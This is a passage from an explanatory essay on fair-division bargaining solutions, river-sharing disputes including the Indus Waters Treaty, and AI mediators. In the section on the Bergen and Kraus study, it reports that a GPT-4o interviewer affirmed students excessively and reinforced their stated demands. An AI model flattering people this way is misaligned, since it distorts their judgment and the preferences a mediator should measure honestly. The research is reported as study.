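Nash's assumptions suggest that he was predicting what bargainers would agree to rather than defining a fair division. He supposed that both people were highly rational and knew each other's preferences. He said his symmetry condition expressed "equality of bargaining skill", although it looks like a principle of equal treatment. Kalai and Smorodinsky likewise said their axioms "describe the behavior of players".

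Nash's second paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), derives a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself. In the best-known model of this kind, published by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, two people take turns making offers. The person who receives an offer can accept it, or reject it and make the next one. A gain that arrives one round later is worth only a fraction δ (delta) as much.

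Suppose whoever makes the offer can keep a share s. The other person could reject the offer, make the next one and keep s in that round, which is worth δs now. So the proposer has to offer δs, and 1 − s = δs. That gives s = 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the proposer keeps about 53 percent. As δ approaches 1, meaning that less is lost by waiting, the proposer's share approaches one half. Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome if neither side makes threats it wouldn't carry out.

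For the river, an even split of this kind gives each district half the most it could gain without the canal limit. The gains are 15 and 30, which again produces a 75–25 division. The canal limit doesn't affect the result because neither side would propose 65–35. Rubinstein's model therefore supports independence of irrelevant alternatives as a forecast, though not necessarily as a principle of fairness.

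In this model, the division also depends heavily on patience. Suppose δ is 0.99 for upstream and 0.95 for downstream, perhaps because downstream's crops are already dying. If upstream makes the first offer, it gets about 84 percent instead of half, and ends up with roughly 85 units of water. Few people would call that division fair, though it may well be what would happen.

Willingness to take risks has a similar effect. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models bargainers who each choose how tough to be, knowing that toughness makes a breakdown more likely. Equally matched bargainers split the gains equally, but a more risk-averse bargainer gets less.

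The Nash solution has the same property, because the utilities it uses reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose downstream would be just as happy with a sure gain of 9 as with an even chance of 36 or nothing. Its utility might then be the square root of its gain. Maximizing x times the square root of y, instead of x times y, moves the solution from 75–25 to 80–20. A district that can't take risks with its water supply loses 5 units for that reason alone.

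Scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because it only covers changes of unit, such as from dollars to euros. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* gives an example in which two parties choose a point between 0 and 1, one preferring 0 and the other 1. With one plausible pair of utilities, both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions lie at one half. If the first party's losses are squared, both solutions move to around 0.6, even though that party still ranks the points in the same order. A mediator therefore needs more than the parties' rankings to apply either formula, which is difficult for an AI system that has to infer utilities from what people say.

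A mediator could still reasonably use the Nash solution as a standard, because it approximates what the parties would agree to if they were equally patient and skilled. Proposing it therefore removes the advantage of being a better negotiator. In the 89–11 deal, it would have protected downstream from upstream's bluff, but not from downstream's own weak fallback.

### What people agree to in experiments

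If the formulas are forecasts, experiments can test them. *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports such a test with 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all of them students. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs the players sold for real money. They could chat and exchange as many proposals as they liked. In the 12 versions of the game, players differed in how many eggs their hens laid, how much tax they paid and how many hens they would keep if the talks failed. Each player could see how much the other would earn.

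About 86 percent of pairs reached agreement, and 99 percent of the agreements distributed all the hens. The most common result, at 45.5 percent of agreements, gave both players the same earnings. The Nash solution accounted for 27.7 percent, the egalitarian solution for 24.4 percent and Kalai–Smorodinsky for 12.7 percent. These figures overlap because in some versions two formulas give the same answer.

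Equal earnings differ from the egalitarian solution, which equalizes each side's gain over its no-deal outcome. On the river, the two districts would earn equal amounts, about 66.7 each, if upstream got about 66.7 units and downstream got 33.3. Both would accept that division over no deal, but none of the four formulas produces it.

Scale invariance fit the results especially badly. When both players' hens laid one egg each, nearly all pairs split the hens 75–75. When one player's hens laid two eggs each, most pairs gave that player 50 hens and the other 100, so that both earned the same. Under scale invariance, the extra eggs should not have changed the split.

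Some players even accepted less than they would have had by walking away, which all the standard theories rule out. In five versions, equal earnings would have left the stronger player worse off than no deal. Even so, 32 percent of agreements were equal when the stronger player had to give up 17 percent of the no-deal payoff, about 19 percent were equal when the loss was 44 percent, and none were when it was 62 percent. Talks also failed more often in these versions. Navarro and Veszteg report that in 64 percent of the pairs that failed to agree, the player with the weaker fallback refused to earn less than the other, even when the first offer was better than no deal.

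A rule called "deal-me-out" came closest to the agreements on average. It divides earnings equally unless that would leave one person worse off than with no deal. In that case, that person gets exactly their no-deal payoff and the other gets the rest. The egalitarian solution came second. A mediator who only wanted the parties to agree might do better by proposing one of these divisions than the Nash solution.

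Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, had players earn their no-deal payoffs instead of receiving them from the experimenters. Players still made less use of a strong fallback position than theory predicts, which suggests that unearned payoffs don't fully explain this behavior.

In one experiment, though, pairs chose equal payoffs less often as the equal deal paid less. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, gave 112 participants at an English university 22 bargaining problems, each with only two or three possible deals. Pairs had two minutes to agree, or they got nothing. In one series, they could choose equal payoffs or one of two unequal deals, which paid 40 to one player and 120 to the other. When the equal deal paid 80 each, 95 percent of pairs chose it, compared with 83 percent at 70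 each, 79 percent at 60 and 46 percent at 50. Only 4 percent chose it at 40 each, when an unequal deal would have given one player 120 without reducing the other's payoff.

If players care only about their own money, the Nash solution predicts that they will switch abruptly from the equal deal to the unequal one as the equal payoff falls from 70 to 60 each, because 70 × 70 is more than 40 × 120 and 60 × 60 is less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution predicts the equal deal down to 50 each. The gradual decline in equal deals fits neither prediction, though Galeotti and colleagues point out that a mixture of selfish and more generous players could produce it under either theory.

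They also tested independence of irrelevant alternatives by removing one of the two unequal deals. Under that principle, the equal deal should have been at least as popular as before. When the equal deal gave each side 50, the share of pairs choosing it fell from 46 to 32 percent. Across all the problems, the share fell from 40 to 35 percent, a small difference that just reached statistical significance. This is probably because an equal deal looks like a compromise when it sits between two extremes, and loses some of that appeal when one is removed.

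Navarro and Veszteg, by contrast, found that the condition held up well. But they tested it with taxes that made some extreme divisions less profitable, a subtler change than removing one of three options from the screen. The list of options a human or AI mediator presents can affect what people choose, even when nobody picks the option that was added.

All of this evidence comes from experiments with small stakes, mostly with students, who could see exactly what each deal was worth to the other side. Two districts arguing over a river usually lack that information, which makes it much harder to insist on equal earnings.

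### The coin-flip objection

Some resources can't be divided. Suppose two villages both want a well, and there is money for only one. Giving it to either village leaves the other with a gain of zero, so the product of gains is zero. A lottery that gives the first village a chance p of getting the well has a product proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The Nash solution is therefore to flip a coin, and so is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Nash anticipated this and accepted that a fair bargain might consist of drawing lots.

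Peitler argues that this is irrational. In the standard theory of decisions under risk, the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. That average can't be higher than the value of the best outcome, so a mediator or arbitrator who follows that theory can't rank the coin flip above both giving the well to the first village and giving it to the second. Yet the Nash solution selects the flip over both of these outcomes.

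In Peitler's view, fairness requires considering everyone's interests equally, which doesn't have to mean giving them equal chances. Many people would still call the coin flip fairer because it gives both villages a chance, but he thinks this reaction comes from considerations that the theory is supposed to set aside. The villagers may care how the decision is made, in which case a public flip really is a better outcome for them. The flip may also just be a convenient way to break a tie, or it may protect against a biased arbitrator.

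To separate these motives, Peitler imagines a coin flip that might destroy the prize. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions imply that any risk short of certainty is worth taking, even a 99 percent chance that nobody gets the well, as long as the remaining 1 percent is shared equally. That is a serious problem for both. But Peitler's own position, that equal chances aren't worth any risk at all, also seems too strong. Plenty of people would accept a small risk of losing the well to avoid simply handing it to one village.

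The experiment by Galeotti and colleagues suggests that people like to draw lots only in certain situations. When players chose between two unequal deals that mirrored each other, they used rock-paper-scissors in 25 percent of games. When they chose between an equal deal and a single unequal one, they did so in only 2 percent. They seem to have used it to break ties between similar claims, which Peitler's theory allows, and not as a general way to settle disagreements.

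His alternative, the *relative utilitarian* solution, divides each party's gain by the most that party could gain, then picks the deal where these fractions have the largest sum. It remains scale invariant, so it avoids comparing raw gains between people, but it doesn't require that both parties benefit much. It rates giving the well to either village as equally good.

On the river, the sum is x/30 + y/50, which is largest at 65–35. Downstream gets all of its best possible gain and upstream gets a sixth of its own. The result is also very sensitive to the canal's capacity. If the canal could carry 40 units, the sum would be the same for every efficient division from 60–40 to 90–10, so the rule would not select one. If it could carry 39, the sum would be largest only at 61–39. Upstream would object that a one-unit difference in someone else's canal had decided the whole dispute against it.

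## Should a fair share reflect power, need or existing rights?

All four bargaining formulas start from what each district would get without a deal. A district that can change its own no-deal outcome, or the other side's, can therefore change the division the formulas recommend.

### What a dam does to the formulas

Suppose the upstream district builds a dam. Without an agreement it can now secure 80 units of water instead of 60, and only 5 units reach downstream's canal instead of 10. If a deal gives upstream u units, upstream gains u − 80 and downstream gains 2(100 − u) − 10. The product of these gains is largest when u is 87.5. The other formulas also give upstream more water than before the dam.

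| Solution | Before the dam (upstream–downstream) | After the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 65–35 | 80–20 |
| Nash | 75–25 | 87.5–12.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 76.4–23.6 | 87.5–12.5 |
| Egalitarian | 80–20 | 90–10 |

Under the Nash solution, downstream loses half its water, although the river carries as much as before and neither district's needs have changed. Upstream gets 12.5 extra units a year even if it never closes the dam's gates. Together the districts are worse off, even before counting the cost of the dam, because the water was worth 125 to them when split 75–25 and is worth 112.5 when split 87.5–12.5. If an AI mediator's developer published its formula, upstream could calculate the return on a dam before building it.

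Defenders of the formulas usually argue that a powerful party will refuse any deal that ignores its power. After the dam, a 75–25 split would leave upstream 5 units worse off than no deal. If the mediator insisted on that split, upstream would refuse, and downstream would get 5 units instead of the 12.5 it could have had.

Similar arguments come up in climate policy. In *Climate Change Justice*, the law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach opposed designing climate agreements around claims of justice. The international lawyers Prost and Torres Camprubí replied that this "realism" is itself a view of fairness. In their reading, it would have poor countries forget past wrongs because remedying them is too complicated, and it rules out equal emissions per person because large emitters would find the cost unacceptable.

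Critics of the formulas object that the power to hurt someone doesn't create a claim against them. For example, a person who could burn down a barn isn't owed part of the grain inside. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that dividing things according to each side's ability to threaten is not a conception of justice.

Both arguments can be right, because power can limit which deals are possible without determining which of them is fair. If 75–25 was fair before the dam, a mediator could propose the closest division that upstream would still sign, which gives upstream just over 80 units. The "deal-me-out" rule from the bargaining experiments works the same way. The Nash solution gives upstream about 7 units more, and upstream might hold out for them because it would lose very little if the talks failed.

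### Equal shares, needs and claims

If power isn't a good basis for a division, the mediator needs another one. Equal shares are the simplest, but it isn't obvious whether they should be equal between districts or between people. An equal split between the districts gives each 50%. If downstream has four times as many people, an equal split between people gives it 80%, more than twice what its canal can carry.

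Dividing water by need means ranking its uses, usually with drinking water first. In a 1999 review of 145 international freshwater treaties, the geographer Aaron Wolf found that negotiators had gradually moved from arguing about rights to arguing about needs, such as water for irrigation. Needs may be easier to measure than rights, but they partly depend on past choices, since a district needs more water if it grows crops that use a lot of it and never repairs its canals.

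Sometimes the parties accept each other's claims and there still isn't enough to meet them all. Suppose the districts have agreed on 75 units for upstream and 25 for downstream, and then a drought cuts the river to 60 units, or even 20. Economists have studied several rules for such cases, mostly with bankruptcies in mind.

| Rule | River yields 60 | River yields 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 45–15 | 15–5 |
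| Constrained equal awards | 35–25 | 10–10 |
| Talmud | 47.5–12.5 | 10–10 |

The *proportional rule* gives each party the same fraction of its claim, here 60 percent in the milder drought and 20 percent in the severe one.

*Constrained equal awards* gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. An equal split of 60 units would be 30 each, but downstream claims only 25, so upstream gets the other 5.

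The *Talmud rule* comes from ancient Jewish rulings on disputed property. With two parties, each first concedes whatever it doesn't claim. Downstream claims 25 of the 60 units, so it concedes 35. Upstream claims more than the whole river, so it concedes nothing. They then split the 25 contested units equally. In 1985 the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed that a single rule of this kind accounts for a set of estate rulings that had puzzled scholars for centuries.

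In both droughts, none of the rules is better for Downstream than constrained equal awards. Upstream does best under the Talmud rule in the milder drought and under the proportional rule in the severe one.

These rules take the claims as given. Under the proportional rule, upstream could raise its share of the 60 units from 45 to 51.4 by doubling its claim to 150, though this would gain it nothing under the other two rules. But if the original claims came from a deal shaped by the bargaining power a dam gave one side, all three rules would preserve that side's advantage during the drought.

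### Rights to a river

States have long disagreed about who has a right to a river that crosses a border. *Theories of allocation*, an online guide to the UN Watercourses Convention, describes two opposing doctrines. Absolute territorial sovereignty, also called the Harmon doctrine, lets a state use the water within its borders as it likes, regardless of the effects downstream. Absolute territorial integrity lets a downstream state forbid upstream development that would interfere with the natural flow.

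Ambec and Sprumont (2002), in *Sharing a river*, found a way to combine the two ideas when the users along a river can pay each other. Every group of users should get at least what it could achieve with the water it controls, which respects sovereignty, and no more than it would get if the other users didn't exist, which is the most that a right to the natural flow could promise. Only one distribution meets both conditions, and it gives each user, starting at the source, the value that user adds by joining those upstream.

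Suppose 90 units enter the river in the upstream district and 10 in the downstream district. Upstream could make 90 from its own water, and it would also make 90 if downstream didn't exist, so under this rule it must end up with exactly 90. The most valuable division of the water is 65–35, worth 135 in total, which leaves 45 for downstream after it pays upstream 25 for the extra water.

The dam doesn't affect this result, because it doesn't change where the water enters the river. With payments allowed, the Nash solution would give upstream a total of 87.5 before the dam and 102.5 after it.

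But upstream gains nothing by cooperating under this scheme. Cooperation creates 25 more in value than each district using only its own water, and downstream gets all of it. The scheme also rewards a district for where the rain happens to fall, and it assumes that each user always wants more water, which isn't true of a district with a small canal. Ambec and Ehlers (2006), in *Sharing a River among Satiable Countries*, extended the theory to users whose needs can be met. They found that the same distribution is the only compromise between the doctrines if the users outside a group don't cooperate with each other at all.

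International law sets no exact formula for sharing a river. The 1997 UN Watercourses Convention requires states to use a shared river in an "equitable and reasonable" way. It lists factors to consider, including geography and climate, social and economic needs, the number of people who depend on the water, existing and potential uses, and the alternatives available. No use has automatic priority, though states must give special regard to "vital human needs" when uses conflict.

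Under the convention, the weight of each factor depends on the circumstances. On the river, existing use favors upstream's 60 units, while population might favor downstream. An AI mediator could estimate every factor on the list, but the districts disagree mostly about how much each one should count.

### How the World Bank mediated the Indus dispute

The best-known mediation over a river made progress by putting such questions aside. When Britain divided India in August 1947, the new border cut through what the World Bank (2016) calls the largest irrigation system in the world. Most of the water sources were in India, but 10 of the 13 canal systems were in Pakistan, according to *The Indus River Basin* (2007), a case study in the textbook *Bridges Over Water*.

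A temporary agreement kept water flowing to canals in Pakistan until the end of March 1948. The next day, the Indian province of East Punjab cut off the supply. India restored it after talks in May, but insisted that Pakistan had no right to the water, claiming sovereignty over all water in Indian territory. Pakistan claimed the water its farmers had historically used and wanted to take the case to the World Court, while India preferred a commission of judges from both countries.

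In 1951 Eugene Black, the president of the World Bank, offered to help the two countries reach a settlement. Both had applied to the Bank for loans to develop the same river, and Black worried that a bitter conflict between two of the Bank's largest potential customers would make it harder for the Bank to borrow. He proposed that engineers from the two countries develop a joint plan for the basin "without relation to past negotiations and past claims".

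The engineers couldn't agree on a plan, so in October 1953 each side submitted its own. The two plans assumed almost the same amount of usable water, but India wanted 29 million acre-feet a year and Pakistan offered it 15.5. (An acre-foot is about 1,235 cubic meters.) Revised plans came closer, but India still wanted all the water in the three eastern rivers, while Pakistan wanted 70 percent of it.

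In February 1954 the Bank gave up on joint management, which it considered the better plan but politically out of reach, and proposed dividing the rivers instead. India would get the three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej, with 32.6 million acre-feet. Pakistan would get nearly all of the western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, with 136 million. India's share came to about 19 percent, roughly midway between the 13 percent Pakistan had first offered and the 24 percent India had first asked for, though these figures don't count the water in quite the same way.

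India accepted within two months. Pakistan hesitated because it would lose rivers its farmers already used, and it doubted that the western rivers could replace them. The Bank's own studies confirmed that, without reservoirs, they couldn't at critical times in the growing season. India and Pakistan then argued for years over which new works only replaced what Pakistan was losing, making them India's responsibility, and which were new development.

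In 1959 Black suggested that India pay a fixed sum instead. India agreed to contribute £62 million, and Black raised nearly $900 million from other donors for dams, canals and wells. Pakistan could keep drawing water from the eastern rivers for ten years while it built the new works. India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in September 1960, and the Bank signed it too.

The treaty let India say it had full control of three rivers, and let Pakistan say it had most of the water and replacements for what it had lost. The settlement gave up the benefits of running the basin as one system and depended on money that very few mediators could raise. An AI mediator might well have found the same division of the rivers, but Pakistan wouldn't have accepted it without the replacement reservoirs.

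The treaty survived several wars, and its procedures resolved some later disputes. When Pakistan objected to India's Baglihar dam on the Chenab, a neutral expert approved most of the design in 2007 but reduced its working storage from 37.5 to 32.5 million cubic meters, still far above the 6.22 million Pakistan had wanted. The two countries had still not proposed any projects under the treaty's provisions for future cooperation.

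In April 2025, a day after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". It accused Pakistan of supporting the attack, which Pakistan denied. More than 300 million people depend on the Indus basin, according to Chatham House (2026). On August 31, 2026, a court of arbitration in The Hague ruled unanimously that neither country can suspend the treaty on its own and that it "remains fully in force", as Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports. The court also limited work on another Indian dam until after a neutral expert's decision, expected in July 2027.

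India took no part in the latest phase of the case and rejected the ruling. On November 20, 2026, a government spokesman said there was "absolutely no change" in India's position (Bishnu J, 2026, *India says no change in Indus Waters Treaty position*).

Pakistan therefore has a legal right that the court cannot enforce. India's power is also limited for now. Analysts quoted in *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters* (Krishnan, 2026) say that India lacks the dams and canals to hold back the western rivers and would need years or decades to build them. A former Indian diplomat told Krishnan that suspending the treaty still gives India leverage. If India built the dams and canals, Pakistan would be in much the same position as the downstream district after the dam.

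Black's decision to leave past claims aside is not to blame for all of this. India linked the suspension to terrorism, although it had earlier asked to renegotiate the treaty, citing climate change and new dam technology among other reasons. The division lasted about 65 years between two countries that agreed on very little else.

### Why the parties disagree about what is fair

India argued from sovereignty and Pakistan from historical use, and each principle favored the country that used it. People can sincerely argue for principles that favor them. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein (1997) describe experiments in which pairs of people negotiated over a lawsuit between an injured motorcyclist and a driver. Both read the same evidence from a real case. Each then privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, before they tried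 to settle.

When people learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, the motorcyclist's side guessed an average of about $18,600 more than the driver's side, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 percent failed to settle. The bias seems to come largely from how people read the evidence once they have a stake in it.

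Telling people about the bias didn't help, because they expected it in their opponents and not in themselves. In another experiment, asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case reduced failures from 35 to 4 percent. An AI mediator could ask each district to do this before the talks. But the parties in the lawsuit had a judge's decision to predict, and many water disputes have no such answer for the parties to converge on.

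AI systems that negotiate for people can have a similar problem without any self-serving bias. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) used agents that learn to play games as a simplified model of two companies that separately train negotiating systems. In one game, two agents each choose option B or S. They get 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 each if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. The utilitarian rule favors B, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2, while the egalitarian rule favors S. The Nash rule favors a coin flip between both choosing B and both choosing S, for average payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

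Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, they usually cooperated. In games like the one above, pairs did slightly worse when both agents had learned the same idea of a good outcome, and much worse when they had learned different ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, some agents treated a partner's attempt to make the outcome more equal as cheating, and punished it.

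The remedy they tested was an agent that accepts several standards and switches when its partner seems to be following a different one. Pairs then failed only if they had no standard in common. But a flexible agent paired with a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn one's standard, so a developer who expects to face flexible agents has a reason to build a stubborn one. The agents also knew each other's payoffs exactly, which would make it easier than in most real disputes to tell whether a partner was cheating or following a different standard.

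Some later work looks for agreements that don't require a shared standard. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé (2024), considers negotiating programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate if their first demands clash. Under fairly mild assumptions about what the players believe, each player does best with a program that will renegotiate at least down to the lowest payoff that player would get in any efficient deal. Both are then sure of at least that much, but renegotiation can't guarantee them more. On the river before the dam, that would secure 65 units for upstream and 10 for downstream, and leave the other 25 in dispute.

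## How well can AI systems find good deals from what the parties tell them?

Bargaining formulas require numbers, but people in a dispute mostly supply demands, complaints and history. To propose terms, an AI mediator has to learn what each party cares about, estimate how much different deals would be worth to them, search for deals that score well on those estimates, and pick one. It can make mistakes at every step. The parties can also mislead it, and they often have good reason to.

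### From an interview to a proposal

Suppose the downstream district's negotiator tells the system, "We can't get through August on what we have, and I can't go home with nothing." The system has to find out how much water the district needs in August, whether it would accept less in wet years in return for a guarantee in dry ones, and how much of the urgency is about the negotiator's own job. Asking negotiators to score possible deals rarely helps, since few people could say that one draft treaty is worth 62 to them and another 48.

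Ian Clarke, who founded *Mediator.ai*, thinks this difficulty is why hardly anyone uses the Nash solution in practice. He wrote in *Show HN*, under the username sanity, that LLMs are bad at producing such numbers directly but good at making comparisons, which can be used to estimate them.

A standard way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model. An LLM reads downstream's interview and predicts which of two drafts downstream would prefer, repeating this for many pairs. The Bradley–Terry model then gives each draft a score, chosen so that the difference between two scores matches how often one draft beats the other. A draft that beats another 73 percent of the time scores 1 point higher, and one that wins 95 percent of the time scores about 3 points higher.

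These scores measure how reliably the LLM can tell two drafts apart, not how much more a party gains from one than the other. If one draft gives downstream 20 units of water and another gives 21, with everything else equal, the second will win almost every time and score far higher, although one unit is a small gain. The scores rank the drafts correctly but misstate the size of the differences between them, which the Nash solution depends on. The system could avoid this problem by asking about gambles, such as whether downstream would rather have 25 units for certain or an even chance of 15 or 35. But people find such questions hard, and an LLM answering on their behalf is guessing.

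Once a system can score drafts, it has to find good ones. On the river there are only 26 whole-number divisions from 65–35 to 90–10, so a computer could try them all. But an agreement with ten clauses and four versions of each has over a million combinations. Mediator.ai uses a genetic algorithm. Such algorithms generally score a batch of drafts, keep the best, mix their clauses, make some random changes and repeat.

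The company's website illustrates this with two fictional partners in a bakery, Maya and Daniel. They had agreed to split the business equally, but Maya now wants 70 percent. The system proposes giving her 60 percent, with a way for Daniel to get back to half. Several readers of the launch post took Daniel's side because he had taken a second job that paid the rent on their shared apartment. The Nash solution counts that rent only if it changes how much each partner values the terms or what each would have without a deal. A reader who thinks Daniel has earned his half is using a different standard of fairness, so better estimates of the partners' preferences wouldn't settle the disagreement.

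### How much an interview reveals

In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus tested how well an AI interviewer learns what someone wants. They asked 38 students to prepare for a negotiation with two imaginary roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student talked for eight to ten minutes with either a professional mediator or a system built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The system's instructions were to help students work out their own priorities and limits, and not to suggest outcomes.

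The system judged the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did. Its typical error was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. Students' trust in the mediator and their confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups.

But the AI system agreed with people too much. About 37 percent of its messages contained affirmation, compared with 19 percent of the human mediators' messages. After talking to the AI, students rated the three issues 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while students who talked to a human rated them 0.36 points less important. An interviewer that keeps telling people their demands are reasonable may therefore strengthen the preferences it is trying to measure.

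Bergen and Kraus then told the system to affirm less and challenge vague answers. In a second study, with 22 students, the share of affirming messages fell to 17 percent. Confidence in negotiating still rose, but the increase in trust was no longer statistically significant. Neither study included an actual negotiation, so there were no deals to assess for fairness or efficiency.

### Training a model to reach the Nash solution

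A system could also learn to produce deals directly from records of past negotiations. But people often fix on the first offer or settle early, so a model trained on their deals learns to make the same mistakes. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) tries to correct for this with a diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators. The model starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a payoff for each party.

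The inputs include each party's no-deal outcome, resources and priorities. During the last refining steps, the system also calculates a penalty and shifts the payoffs to reduce it. The penalty grows if a party would get less than its no-deal outcome, if the product of the parties' gains is too small, or if the result is inefficient. Applying the penalty only at the end lets the model first find roughly where realistic deals lie.

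In every test case, all parties did at least as well as they would have without a deal. The method reached 99 percent of the Nash benchmark on artificial problems with a known answer. It reached 89 percent on one collection of human negotiations and 54 percent on another, CaSiNo, in which people play campers dividing up food, water and firewood. These scores on human negotiations were 20 to 60 percentage points higher than those of generative models without the penalty.

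A score like that doesn't show who lost out. On the river, 65–35 and 85–15 both reach 56 percent of the largest possible product of gains, though the first division is downstream's best and the second leaves it with only 15 units. The model also outputs only payoffs, so a mediator would still have to find terms that deliver them. Like any method that takes no-deal outcomes as inputs, it depends on someone reporting them truthfully.

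### Using only the direction each party prefers

The procedure from *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* does not use utilities. The mediator repeatedly asks each party whether a slightly different proposal would be better, and can work out the party's preferred direction of change from its answers of yes, no or indifferent.

Gupta, Murthy and their coauthors prove that no method can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from the parties' preferred directions alone. Both solutions can shift when a party feels its losses more strongly, even if its preferred directions stay the same.

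The paper therefore proposes making each party's pull on the proposal proportional to the distance between the current proposal and that party's favorite outcome. If every party pulled with equal force, two parties pulling in opposite directions would cancel each other out. The proposal would never move, and whoever wrote the first draft would get their way. With proportional pulls, if upstream's favorite split of the river is 90–10 and downstream's is 65–35, the pulls balance halfway between them, at 77.5–22.5.

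Under the new solution, a party gains nothing by exaggerating how strongly it feels. In one simulation, ten agents had to choose positions on a map, and the researchers distorted the stated costs of half of them without changing the order of their preferences. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions shifted heavily in favor of those agents, while the new solution did not change.

A party could still lie about its favorite outcome. If upstream names 100–0 instead of 90–10, the balance moves to 82.5–17.5. The mediator may also need to ask too many questions. In another simulation, a mediator divided an investment fund among up to 50 stocks for ten investors, asking each of them between 1 and 10,000 questions at every step. The results improved with more questions and were usually somewhat useful even with few, but people would lose patience quickly. An AI system could answer that many questions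 for each party, but it would already need to know the party's preferences.

### What a party gains by exaggerating

Because the Nash solution is scale invariant, a district gains nothing by inflating the value of every unit of water by the same factor, but it does gain by overstating how well it would do without a deal.

Suppose upstream claims it would get 70 units without a deal, when it would really get 60. The mediator then maximizes (u − 70)(180 − 2u), where u is upstream's share, which gives upstream 80 units instead of 75. Whenever the canal limit doesn't matter, the Nash division lies halfway between the least upstream says it will accept and the most downstream says it can give up. Each unit that a party adds to its claimed no-deal outcome therefore gets it an extra half unit of water.

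| Upstream's claimed no-deal outcome | Downstream's claimed no-deal outcome | Nash division (upstream–downstream) | Upstream's true gain | Downstream's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (true) | 10 (true) | 75–25 | 15 | 30 |
| 70 | 10 (true) | 80–20 | 20 | 20 |
| 70 | 20 | 75–25 | 15 | 30 |
| 80 | 25 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

If both districts exaggerate by 10 units, they get the same division as if both had told the truth. Neither can safely stop, though, because a district that tells the truth while the other exaggerates loses 5 units. If their exaggerations add up to more than 30 units, the mediator will conclude that no deal is possible, and 30 units of water will go to waste every year.

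The risk of losing the deal discourages large lies, but less so for a party that knows roughly what the other side can accept, which is usually the party with the better lawyers and engineers. If upstream knew that downstream could really accept as little as 10 units, it could claim a no-deal outcome of 88 and get 89.

When a dispute covers several issues, a party can mislead a mediator in subtler ways. It can pretend to care about something it would happily give up, then concede it in return for something it wants. An AI mediator that looks for trades could mistake this for a real concession and reward it.

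River gauges and canal records would show whether upstream can really take 70 units, but not how much a district cares about its orchards. In *Game Over*, a law review essay, Eidenmüller (2024) expects AI tools to make bargaining ranges visible and to make quick agreements near the middle the norm. He also expects sophisticated negotiators to respond by shifting the range. Upstream's dam shifts the range without upstream making any false statement.

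### A limit on every mediator

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that even a perfectly designed procedure can't fully overcome this problem. Their theorem concerns a simple sale. Suppose an upstream farmer could sell one season's water to a downstream farmer. Each knows privately what the water is worth to them, and knows only the range of values the other might have. The ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not make sense, and one farmer's value reveals nothing about the other's. Ideally, a procedure for arranging the sale would have four properties:

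- *Efficiency*: the water changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- *Honesty*: each farmer does best by telling the truth, if the other does too.
- *Voluntary participation*: each farmer, knowing their own value, expects to do at least as well as by walking away.
- *A balanced budget*: the seller receives what the buyer pays, and nobody else adds money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can have all four. Their result covers long negotiations with a skilled mediator as well as simple forms and auctions. A mediator could get the same results as any of these procedures by asking the farmers for their true values and then playing each farmer's best strategy for them, so the proof only has to show that no such mediator can achieve all four.

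Suppose the water is worth $50 to the seller and $70 to the buyer. One way to get both to tell the truth is to charge the buyer the seller's reported value, $50, and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, $70. Each farmer's report then affects whether the sale happens but not the price that farmer pays or receives, so neither has a reason to lie. But someone has to supply the missing $20. The theorem implies that no other set of payments can avoid such a shortfall on average without giving up one of the other properties.

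If each farmer's value for the water is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best procedure that needs no outside money arranges a sale only when the buyer values the water at least $25 more than the seller. A seller who values it at $50 and a buyer who values it at $70 therefore don't trade, although both could have gained. On average, this procedure achieves about 84 percent of the possible gains.

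The theorem therefore means that no mediator can guarantee finding every worthwhile deal between self-interested parties who can keep secrets and walk away. More intelligence doesn't help, because the obstacle is what the parties choose to reveal. Information from other sources might help. Outside money can too, and the World Bank used it on the Indus, though mostly for other reasons.

The problem also disappears when everyone knows that a particular deal would benefit both sides. If it is common knowledge that upstream can get at most 70 units without an agreement and downstream at most 20, a mediator can propose 75–25 without asking either side anything. Neither side gains by lying, but the mediator also can't adjust the proposal to anything they might have told it.

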